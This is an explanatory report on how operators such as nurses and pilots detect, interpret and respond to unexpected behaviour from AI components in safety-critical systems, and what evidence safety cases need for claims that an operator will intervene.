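# How operators respond to unexpected behaviour in safety-critical AI systems, and how safety cases should treat it

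## The operator, the AI component and the safety case

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage their surroundings. Examples include flight controls, reactor protection systems, driver assistance and infusion pumps. Many of these systems now run largely by themselves, but a nearby operator supervises them and must step in when something goes wrong. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a nurse or a member of the control-room staff. A growing number of these systems also contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer.

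Such a system will eventually do something the operator did not predict. This is unexpected behaviour, whether the system or the operator is right. For example, an autopilot that begins to climb when the pilot expected level flight has behaved unexpectedly, even if the climb was correct and the pilot had forgotten an instruction.

Designers commonly rely on the operator as the safeguard when an AI system behaves unexpectedly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, examined this practice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and concluded that adding a person is unlikely, on its own, to stop a system from producing harmful results. Much depends on what the person can see, what they know, and what power they have over the system.

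### In, on and in command of the loop

Three stock phrases describe that power: in the loop, on the loop and in command. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out. If a pump proposes each dose change and waits for a nurse to approve it, the nurse is in the loop. If the pump changes the dose by itself while the nurse watches the readings and can interrupt, the nurse is on the loop. A person in command has wider authority and decides whether to use the pump at all, for which patients, and when to stop using it.

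The phrases "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" appear together in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group drew up and which are not law. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, attributes them to the "EU AI Safety Act" and cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act in its bibliography, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* contains none of the three. "Human-in-command" was in EU use by 2017, when the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence*. In the EESC's press release, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, used the phrase for control over "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Engineers were already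 using the other two phrases before the 2019 guidelines. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 paper for the contrast between in and on the loop.

The misattribution matters because people use the terms differently. In its compliance guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, presents definitions close to those of the 2019 guidelines alongside the text of Article 14. It defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, which it concedes is often neither possible nor desirable. Adelard sets a weaker requirement, human mediation of "all or key decisions". The two differ more on what it means for a human to be in command. AESIA includes the choice not to use the system in a given situation, while Adelard means that the AI system acts only on request and performs only specified tasks. Readers of a safety document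 therefore learn very little from the phrase "human-in-command oversight" unless the document also specifies who can do what.

Chiodo and colleagues model the machine as a program that consults a person at certain points. They call a consultation "real" only if the person's answer can lead to more than one output, not counting the power to halt everything. If there are no real consultations, the person is a trivial monitor, who can stop the process but not otherwise shape it. A single real consultation at the end is what they call endpoint action, as when a route planner lists several routes and the driver picks one. With repeated real consultations, the person works with the machine throughout and has more chances to catch a problem before it reaches the output, but the combined behaviour becomes harder to predict.

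For safety purposes, it is useful to define a human-in-the-loop system broadly, as any system whose safe operation depends on a person approving, correcting or taking over from the machine. This includes systems where a nurse only watches the machine. Whether the operator can steer the machine or only stop it matters a good deal, because stopping is not always safe.

### Three sources of unexpected behaviour

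With conventional software, engineers can in principle write down what the system should do for every input and check that it does. They mostly use machine learning when they cannot do this. For example, they cannot spell out the requirement "identify people in the image" pixel by pixel, so the training examples serve as the real specification. Adelard traces surprises in operation to three sources.

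The most familiar kind of unexpected behaviour is failure, where the AI component produces a wrong output. This is more likely on inputs that were scarce in the training data, for instance when another part of the system has broken and is sending it unusual readings. Text-generating models can also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, plausible falsehoods. Adelard thinks developers cannot in general eliminate hallucinations from large language models.

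Badly written requirements are another source of unexpected behaviour. The component does what its developers specified, but the specification is wrong, incomplete or ambiguous. For example, it may not say whether a person on a poster counts as a person, and nobody may notice the omission until a vehicle brakes for a poster.

The remaining source is correct but unfamiliar behaviour. An AI system may reach its goal in a way that neither developers nor operators anticipated. Adelard is particularly concerned about systems that plan several steps ahead, because their first actions can look so odd, or so much like a fault, that a human or automatic monitor stops them.

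Suppose an insulin pump in intensive care sharply cuts the dose while the patient's blood sugar is still high. A faulty sensor may have reported a false low. The developers may have penalised low blood sugar so heavily in training that the pump now routinely gives too little insulin. Or the patient's blood sugar may be falling so fast that the old dose would have carried it well below the safe range, in which case the cut is right. These cases can look the same from the bedside. The nurse should override the pump if the sensor is faulty or the training was skewed, but leave it alone if blood sugar is falling fast, because a nurse who restored the old dose then would create the danger that the pump was avoiding.

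So an intervention is not a success just because it happened, and a hospital that counted overrides as proof of vigilance would wrongly include that override. Telling nurses to trust the pump when it behaves strangely would not solve the problem, because they would then also fail to act on the faulty sensor. Operators can also lose trust without being told to. Adelard notes that after many false alarms, people may ignore an AI sensor even when the alarm is genuine.

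Some errors also cause no surprise because they produce no observable symptom. Adelard gives the example of an output that is wrong but highly plausible. An operator who relies on surprise to detect errors will miss these.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the pump will not give a dangerous overdose". Evidence includes test results, analyses, training records and service history. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable. Large claims are broken down into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence. A reviewer's job is to look for claims that have no evidence, or whose evidence supports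 something else.

AI components put this structure under strain at a predictable place. Their outputs can change abruptly between similar inputs, so a good result on one test case tells the developer little about its neighbours, and nobody can test every possible camera image. Adelard considers it very unlikely that a developer can build enough confidence in the AI component alone, and expects the case to rest on the system around it. The consultancy lists three claims that could carry the weight:

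- the rest of the system can tolerate the component's failures without any hazard arising;
- the component could cause a hazard, but something else, automatic or human, prevents it;
- the component could cause a hazard, but its use removes larger risks, and what remains is as low as reasonably practicable.

A developer may combine them, making different claims for different hazards. Where the claim is prevention, the work tends to fall to a person, because if conventional software could tell right outputs from wrong ones on every input, the developer would have used it instead of AI.

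Here is how the result often looks, in a deliberately thin example of four lines:

1. Hazard: the pump delivers far more insulin than the patient needs.
2. Claim: the risk of harm from such an overdose is acceptably low in this intensive care unit.
3. Argument: the AI component will sometimes set too high a dose, but the operator will intervene before the patient comes to harm.
4. Evidence: every nurse on the unit has completed the pump training, and the overdose alarm sounded in every bench test.

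The mitigation, "the operator will intervene", is an operator claim, a statement that a person will do something on which safety depends. The fourth line does not support it. Training records show that nurses attended a course, and bench tests show that the alarm sounds under test conditions. Neither shows what a nurse with other patients to look after will do when the alarm sounds, or what happens when the dose is wrong and the alarm stays silent. [Arguments for autonomous systems](#) can be far more elaborate than this one and still have the same defect.

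### Four conditions of an operator claim

The claim that "the operator will intervene" combines several predictions. Adelard illustrates this with the safety driver of an autonomous car, who has to recognise that the car is driving unsafely and then act early enough to stop it or avoid the collision. A full breakdown gives four conditions that the operator must meet for the claim to hold.

An operator can respond to unexpected behaviour only if something draws attention to it, and the system itself may not do so. One of the flawed assumptions the EDPS lists is that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual situation. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the decision to a person.

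The operator needs to understand unexpected behaviour well enough to tell whether it is dangerous, but need not fully diagnose it. Adelard separates controlling an error, which stops further harm, from explaining it. A nurse, for example, can stop an overdose without knowing what caused it, but she must be able to distinguish a dangerous dose from an unusual but correct one.

The operator must choose the right response, including doing nothing when the machine is right. Lack of knowledge can prevent this, but so can fear. The EDPS points out that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

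The total time an operator takes to notice an error, understand it, choose a response and act must be shorter than the time between the error and the harm. This total includes the transfer of control, which can itself be a hazard. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, identifies the handover between human and machine as a particular concern.

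These conditions multiply. If N, U, C and A stand for noticing, understanding, choosing rightly and acting in time, then

P(successful intervention) = P(N) × P(U given N) × P(C given N and U) × P(A given N, U and C).

If an operator has a 95% chance of completing each of the four steps, given success at the earlier ones, the chance of completing all four is only about 81%. These figures are invented, but they show why excellent evidence for one step is not enough if the safety case has none for the others. Article 14 of the EU AI Act divides the task in roughly the same way. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, decide to disregard it and intervene, but sets no time limit for doing so.

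### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself undermines the abilities on which such claims depend. She wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. In her account, a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones. The operator's main remaining tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

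Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

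Knowledge also deteriorates without practice. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who controlled it by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called to an emergency by an alarm has no time to do this and must act quickly on very little information.

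The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. That may be too strong a claim for a control room, where people also talk, walk about and do other work. Her conclusion that operators must rely on alarms for routine monitoring is easier to accept, but it leaves open who would notice that an alarm had failed. Requiring operators to log the readings does not ensure that they would notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

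Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the plant's owners install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot redo the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to the task in the first place, it is unclear how far that check can be trusted. Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed explicit rules. An AI component gives the operator no such rules to check against, so the difficulty must be greater.

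She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since many compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response that did not depend on the operator. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

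These problems do not justify removing people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, objects that specialists too often treat human variability as a liability to control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. Operators sometimes improvise to rescue a system that its designers had not prepared for trouble. But improvisation draws on experience of the process, and operators get little of that when the automation is dependable. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A developer who shows that the AI component almost never fails has also shown that the operator almost never practises dealing with its failures, so the safety case then needs more evidence that the operator can handle them.

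## Theories of how operators come to expect certain behaviour

Practice builds operators' skill and teaches them what the system normally does. Its behaviour can surprise them only if they expected something else. Psychologists have three accounts of these expectations, based on the operator's picture of how the system works, their grasp of the present situation, and their trust in the machine. The accounts predict different mistakes, so a safety case needs different evidence to rule out the mistakes each one predicts.

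### Mental models

A mental model is what an operator believes about how a system behaves. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguished it from the conceptual model, an accurate, consistent and complete description that designers or teachers create to explain the system. Users form a mental model by using the system and keep adjusting it until it gives workable results, so it has to be useful but need not be correct.

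People predict what a device will do next by "running" a mental model of it. Norman thought they did this poorly. He watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud, then questioned them about the machines. They mixed up the features of different calculators and were unsure what each clear button erased. They all cleared the machine before a new problem, often pressing the button several times, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Norman considered this a sensible simplification, because one rule that works on every calculator saves the user from remembering what each one needs.

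Assuming that one device works like another may only lead to a harmless extra button press on a calculator, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. If a nurse's old pump stopped the infusion whenever she silenced an alarm, she may assume that the new one does too. Norman's account predicts such errors wherever devices look alike but work differently. Like Bainbridge, Norman expected knowledge to fade without use.

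UC Irvine's *Mental models* distinguishes functional models, which work well in everyday use, from structural models, which work well when something breaks down. A nurse with a functional model of a device knows what to press to get a result, while one with a structural model knows how the device's parts produce that result. Structural models are difficult to acquire from use alone, so operators mostly learn functional models from ordinary experience, and these are less helpful in an emergency.

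### Automation that changes mode by itself

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what happens to mental models when a machine has many modes, which are settings that change how it responds to the same input. Their main case was the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. A simple device changes mode only when the user switches it, but the flight management system can also change mode by itself, either when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

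Pilots can also change the mode without meaning to. On one airliner, pilots normally had to select a lower altitude and pull a knob to enter open descent, a mode in which the engines went to idle. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower altitude was enough to enter the mode. This kind of mode change contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

Sarter and Woods called the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour "mode awareness". Little changes during most of a flight, so pilots check the mode indications when they expect a change rather than watching them continuously. A pilot whose mental model lacks a particular mode change will therefore not look for it.

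Operators may know how a system behaves and still not apply that knowledge when they need it. Sarter and Woods asked twenty airline pilots in a simulator how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected, so it could have pushed the throttles forward again. Some pilots could explain the autothrottle's behaviour afterwards but had not applied that knowledge when describing the procedure. One of the four who did disconnect it was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. A nurse might similarly pass a written test on how a pump works and still not use that knowledge at the bedside, so the test could mislead the hospital.

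### Situation awareness

An operator with an excellent mental model can still be wrong about what is happening now. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley treated awareness of the present situation as a central concern in operating any complex system, and divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a nurse perceives that a pump has halved the insulin dose, comprehends that this is odd because the patient's blood sugar is still high, and projects where the blood sugar will be in half an hour if nobody intervenes.

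Endsley identified attention and working memory as critical limits on this process. A good mental model eases both limits, because the operator knows where to look and has fewer separate facts to hold in mind, but it does not remove them. A nurse who understands the pump perfectly can still miss the halved dose if she is busy with another patient.

Surprise depends on projection, because operators are surprised when events differ from what they foresaw. An operator who has stopped projecting will rarely be surprised, so a shift with no reported surprises may have been uneventful or badly supervised.

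### Trust built on performance, process and purpose

Operators often have to decide whether to rely on a machine they do not fully understand. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides this decision when full understanding is impractical. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

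In one theory, people base their trust in automation on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within that intention. A nurse might trust an infusion pump because its past doses were right, because she understands how it calculates them, or because she knows the manufacturer designed it for patients like hers. People also infer one from another, such as a sound method from a good record. Trust based on several of these is more robust than trust based on one.

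Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit the machine:

- Calibration is the match between trust and the automation's real capability. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If resolution is poor, a large fall in capability barely lowers the operator's trust.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A nurse might trust the pump's dose calculations but not its ability to detect a faulty sensor, or trust it less in the hours after surgery.

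They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because their workload is too high. So a log showing that nurses accepted 98% of the pump's doses would not measure how much they trusted it.

Operators who are inclined to trust automation may detect more of its failures than suspicious ones. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured this. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the rest detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but they leave this as a question for further research. A hospital should therefore not assume that choosing sceptical operators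 will make supervision safer.

### Overlap and the charge of circularity

These accounts overlap considerably. Operators use their mental models to make projections, and their trust can rest on the understanding of process that those models provide. Trust affects how often operators check the machine, and so what they perceive. Mode awareness is close to situation awareness of the machine itself.

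The same event can fit theories of mental models, situation awareness and trust. Suppose a nurse fails to notice that a faulty sensor has led a drug pump to cut a patient's dose. She may not have known that the pump relied on a single sensor, a gap in her mental model that would call for training. She may have been busy elsewhere and lost situation awareness, which would call for more staff. Or she may have had time to look but trusted the pump too much to check, which would call for a frank account of its past errors. An investigator who knows only that she missed the change cannot tell which remedy the hospital needs.

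Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to concepts of this kind. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to become less vigilant when automation is reliable. They argued that such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking the first down into things researchers can measure. Folk models also can't be falsified, and people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise the circularity: the operator made an error because they lacked situation awareness, and the error is the evidence that they lacked it. Trust is open to the same criticism if the only sign of excessive trust is that someone relied on a machine that turned out to be wrong.

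Endsley rejected the criticism. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she replied that situation awareness is a valid and distinct concept, that it helps to diagnose how a design could be improved, and that using it does not mean blaming the operator. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, she attributed the criticisms of her model to misreadings of it.

Measuring awareness and trust directly is a better way to avoid this circular reasoning. An experimenter can stop a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The answers give a score before any error has occurred, so researchers can test whether the score predicts errors, and it may not. Researchers can likewise ask people how much they trust a system before those people choose whether to rely on it. These measurements answer Dekker and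 Hollnagel's criticism for experiments, but the criticism still holds for an accident report that infers lost awareness from the crash alone.

They proposed that specialists pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform. This is good advice for a safety case, because "the nurse will maintain situation awareness" is almost impossible to refute, whereas a test could refute "the nurse will notice a halved dose within five minutes". The theories are still useful for choosing the test conditions. Together they give reasons to test nurses who are used to a different pump, have several patients to look after, or have seen the pump work without error for months.

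### What 500 correct outputs teach

Those months without error shape what the nurse expects. Suppose she has watched the pump set 500 doses and all of them were correct. How likely is the next one to be wrong? A standard answer is the rule of succession, which comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n outputs with f failures, it estimates the chance that the next output fails as

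(f + 1) / (n + 2).

With no failures in 500 outputs, this gives 1 in 502, or about 0.2%.

To derive the rule, assume that before the first dose every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of 500 correct doses in a row is (1 − p)^500. Weight each possible rate by that chance and take the average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)^500 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^500 dp = 1/(501 × 502) ÷ 1/501 = 1/502.

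Few nurses would work this out, but it shows what a perfectly rational learner could conclude from the record. The assumptions include that the learner would have recognised any wrong dose, and that every dose is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the patient's condition.

The second assumption fails if errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions, as they tend to with AI components. To take some invented figures, suppose the pump gets 1 dose in 5,000 wrong for most patients, but 1 in 5 wrong for patients with a rare metabolic disorder, who account for 1 dose in every 1,000. Its overall failure rate is

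0.999 × 1/5,000 + 0.001 × 1/5 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,500. Even with the unusual doses scattered at random, a run of 500 correct doses would have about an 82% chance of occurring, so the nurse's record is quite ordinary. Her estimate of 1 in 502 is about five times too pessimistic as an average. For a patient with the rare disorder, it is a hundred times too optimistic.

In practice, one patient receives many of the unusual doses. If a patient with the disorder needs 20 doses, the chance that at least one will be wrong is about 99%, but the nurse's estimate implies about 4%.

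More experience of the same kind makes this worse. After 5,000 correct doses for ordinary patients, the nurse's estimate falls to 1 in 5,002, while the failure rate for the rare disorder is still 1 in 5. She would do better to keep a separate count for each condition. For a condition she has never seen the pump handle, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which reflects her lack of evidence either way.

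But she can keep separate counts only if she knows which conditions were poorly represented in the pump's training data. A condition that she sees every week may have been rare at the hospitals that supplied the data. To trust the pump as specifically as Lee and See recommend, she would therefore need information that she cannot get by watching it.

### What is different about learned systems

The flight management system confused pilots, but engineers had written its rules, and an instructor could in principle have explained every route into open descent. In Norman's terms, an accurate conceptual model existed, even if pilots had not learned it. For an AI component, such a model may not exist. Adelard notes that developers cannot trace a learned system's behaviour back to design decisions as they can with conventional software. This also makes it harder for specialists to prepare operators,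 because methods such as task analysis depend on accurate descriptions of what the system does and clear criteria for success. Without readable rules, operators have to rely more on the system's track record, the kind of evidence that misled the nurse.

Operators also have trouble generalising from an AI component's record. If a colleague can manage a difficult patient, it is reasonable to assume they can manage an easier one. This assumption is much less safe for an AI component, because its performance can vary irregularly across tasks and need not follow human ideas of difficulty. Its behaviour can also change abruptly between similar inputs, which makes testing difficult and can mislead an operator who learns from examples. Experiments have examined how well people predict where an AI system will succeed.

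Fluent language also encourages people to credit a system with understanding. Suppose the pump displays "I have reduced the dose because the patient is eating less after surgery." Coming from a colleague, this would be good evidence that they had looked at the patient's chart and thought about it, but it is weaker evidence from a language model, which may have hallucinated the reason. Adelard warns that people may become overconfident in the output or use the system for tasks it has not been assured for. Over time, they may come to trust it much as they would a person.

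Adelard also states that large language models typically lack a proper notion of the subject they are discussing. This is too sweeping a claim about the strongest current models, but Adelard's warning holds without it. A system can understand a lot about medicine and still be wrong about a particular patient, and a nurse cannot tell from its fluency whether it is wrong.

Research on older forms of automation suggests that wording alone can affect how readily people accept advice, even though it has no bearing on whether the advice is correct. Lee and See describe findings that people respond to computers socially and more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own. Dominant users tended to prefer phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this".

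Finally, an operator's mental model can become wrong if a learned system changes after the operator has got used to it. Adelard points out that retraining a system to correct an error affects its behaviour on all inputs and may introduce new errors elsewhere. The nurse's 500 correct doses would then have come from an earlier version of the pump, even if the screen looked the same. Performance can also shift without an update, if the patients gradually become less like those in the training data. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, note that the accuracy of AI systems often changes over their life cycle.

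### What explanations can and cannot add

If operators cannot read the rules, the system may be able to provide explanations of its behaviour. Norman argued in *Cognitive Engineering* that the correct conceptual model can make a confusing task simple. An explanation of an AI component can supply useful parts of such a model, though usually not all of it.

A general explanation can describe the kinds of cases the system was trained on. If the manufacturer tells nurses that the training data included no patients on dialysis, they know that a good record with other patients is weak evidence of how the system will perform for those on dialysis. The nurse needed this information for her separate counts.

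An explanation of a single output can give the operator something to check. For example, when the pump sharply cuts the insulin dose while blood sugar is still high, it might display "blood sugar falling fast". The nurse can then take a blood sample, which may show that the sensor is faulty, or that the fall is real and the cut may well be right. Such an explanation is much less useful if the developers penalised low blood sugar too heavily in training. The pump would then cut doses too readily, but it could display a true and sensible-sounding reason each time. The nurse would need to see a pattern across many patients to detect the fault.

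An explanation of one dose does not give the operator a rule for predicting the next. It may not even describe how the system reached its output, since some methods construct a plausible account afterwards. Adelard wants operators to be able to query the system's reasoning and data, but concedes that this can be difficult, especially when the system draws on vast amounts of data. Reading the answer also takes time that a nurse may not have.

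An explanation can also increase trust without improving the operator's understanding. Bach and colleagues list overestimating explanations as one way people come to rely too much on AI. Their review had little evidence to draw on, since only 13 of 481 search results met its criteria, which included testing a system in a safety-critical industry with its intended users.

A developer who claims that explanations improve nurses' mental models of the pump can test the claim by showing one group of nurses the pump's past doses with explanations and another group the same doses without them. Both groups then predict what the pump will do for new patients, including some for whom it gets the dose wrong. If the first group predicts no better than the second, the explanations have not improved the nurses' mental models, even if the nurses found them clear or reassuring.

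## Theories of what operators do when the system surprises them

However good their mental model, operators will sometimes predict the system's behaviour wrongly. When they discover that it has done something they did not expect, they experience an automation surprise. They then have to work out what the behaviour means and what to do, often while the situation keeps changing. Much of the theory comes from aviation. Accident investigators, notably those who studied the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, concluded that startle and surprise can severely disrupt pilots' responses.

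### Startle and surprise

Startle is a quick defensive reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. The reflex typically occurs within a tenth of a second and makes people blink, grimace and raise their shoulders, according to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). If the threat persists, a wider stress response follows, in which the heart beats faster and breathing becomes rapid.

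Surprise is a mismatch between what a person observes and what they expected. In *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, Landman (2019) separates it from startle, using a model she and her colleagues first published in 2017, and either can occur alone. Lightning may startle a pilot who knew about the thunderstorms without surprising them. A pump that silently halves a dose may surprise a nurse without startling her.

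Pilots do not always distinguish between "startle" and "surprise". *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among US incident reports from 1994 to 2013. Only 37% of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise.

In Landman's model, a person perceives something, appraises it, acts, and then perceives the result. A fast appraisal detects threats and can trigger startle, while a slower one establishes what the event means. Stress interferes with the slower appraisal and reduces working memory, shifts attention from the person's goals to apparent threats, and makes familiar, simple solutions more attractive. A loud alarm could therefore help a nurse notice an overdose while making it harder for her to think about the cause.

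Wrong expectations can also cause errors without startle. Landman gave non-pilots a false impression of which way their aircraft was tilting, then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. The false impression led some to steer the wrong way, too quickly for the error to come from being overwhelmed. In another experiment, twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, shortly before a simulator test. They still followed the procedure less closely when the stall was unexpected.

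Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 pilots respond to spoken numbers during eight simulated flights, most of which included an event such as an engine failure or a lightning strike. Responses to the numbers were about 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect after accounting for startle and differences between the flights. This is only weak evidence that surprise is harmless, because the events may have been too simple to need much reinterpretation. The delay linked to startle is also tiny compared with the minutes a crew can lose to a wrong interpretation.

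### Explaining odd data away

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the data-frame account to describe how people interpret events that do not fit their expectations. A frame is a story, map or plan that connects a person's observations and gives them meaning. It guides which data the person looks for and how they interpret them, and the data can also change the frame. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes six things that people do with frames: elaborate, question, preserve or compare them, seek new ones, and reframe, which means replacing one interpretation with another.

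Suppose a nurse's frame is that the patient is stable and the pump is working. The pump then sharply cuts the insulin dose while the patient's blood sugar is still high. She may preserve the frame by deciding that the display is out of date, or elaborate it by supposing that the patient's blood sugar has started to fall. If she questions the frame, she may compare it with a rival, such as a faulty sensor, and look for evidence to tell them apart. She reframes when she concludes that the sensor is faulty, and earlier readings she had dismissed may then make sense.

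People often explain odd data away at first and replace their interpretation only later. Klein's group drew partly on 14 accounts of getting lost while driving. A lost driver can "bend the map", explaining away each landmark that does not fit, and make one mistake after another. Landman's model represents this reluctance with one threshold that a mismatch must exceed to register as a surprise and a second threshold between surprise and reframing.

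The activities in the data-frame account have no fixed order, as an early version made explicit, and a person may reframe at once if the evidence is striking. Preserving a frame can also be correct. The nurse is right to dismiss the odd reading if it really is a display glitch.

Experience seems to make people more likely to question a frame. Sieck and colleagues gave military personnel and laypeople a case from Kosovo, in which students almost stopped using a bus after US forces withdrew its armoured escort. The students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, although the obvious explanation was fear of attack. Only 23% of participants with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices.

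### Rebuilding an understanding while flying

Pilots have to make sense of a surprise while the aircraft keeps flying. For *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 airline pilots and collected 48 cases in which something had surprised them. In one, a crew descending after a long night flight received a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, although every airspeed indicator showed the same speed. The wind-shear warning system then failed, after which the autothrottle added power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain spent three or four minutes trying to make sense of this before he switched off the automation and flew by hand.

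He had given up looking for the fault and turned to a task he understood. Rankin and colleagues added this response to the data-frame account as "abandoning the search for a frame". They also added rapid frame-switching, for cases where the pilot soon understands what has happened but has almost no time to change plan. One captain on approach meant to disconnect the autothrottle but pressed the go-around button, which commands full power and a climb. By the time he had disconnected the automation, the aircraft had gained 600 to 700 feet.

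A second person may adopt the first person's explanation instead of forming their own. In one case, a first officer alone in the cockpit saw that one wing tank held 600 kg less fuel than the other and decided that there was a leak. When the captain returned, the first officer presented the problem as a leak, and the captain accepted this. They worked through the leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve. A hospital that asks a second nurse to check a strange dose might therefore do better to let her look at the patient before she hears the first nurse's explanation.

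These are recollections, and 14 of the 20 pilots were instructors or examiners, so the cases cannot show how often crews recover. Rankin and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses. Some pilots wanted to take manual control as soon as the automation confused them, while others preferred to "sit on your hands" and assess the situation first, because a hasty intervention can make things worse.

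Landman tested a short checklist for pilots: relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. The twelve pilots who trained with it planned ahead better than the twelve who trained without it, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early. Pausing to think seems to help once the aircraft is under control.

### The mathematics of surprise

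Information theory offers two measures of surprise. Surprisal measures how improbable an observation was. If a person gave it probability p, its surprisal is

−log₂ p

bits. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes a person's beliefs. If P(h) is their belief in an explanation h before they observe d, and P(h given d) is their belief afterwards, the divergence between the two sets of beliefs is

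D = Σ P(h given d) × log₂ [P(h given d) / P(h)],

where the sum runs over all the explanations they are considering. It is zero if the observation changes nothing.

To take some invented figures, suppose a nurse is 99% sure that the pump is working and gives a 1% chance to a faulty sensor. She thinks a working pump would cut the dose sharply in these circumstances 1 time in 100, and a pump with a faulty sensor 1 time in 2. The pump now makes such a cut. Its probability was

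0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149,

which gives a surprisal of about 6.1 bits. Her belief in a faulty sensor should rise to 0.005/0.0149, or about 34%, and the divergence is

0.336 × log₂(0.336/0.01) + 0.664 × log₂(0.664/0.99) ≈ 1.3 bits.

An event can be improbable without changing what an operator believes. If the pump prints a random two-digit reference number beside each dose, every number has a probability of 1 in 100 and a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, more than the cut. But the number is equally likely whether or not the sensor works, so the divergence is zero and the nurse has no reason to look at it again.

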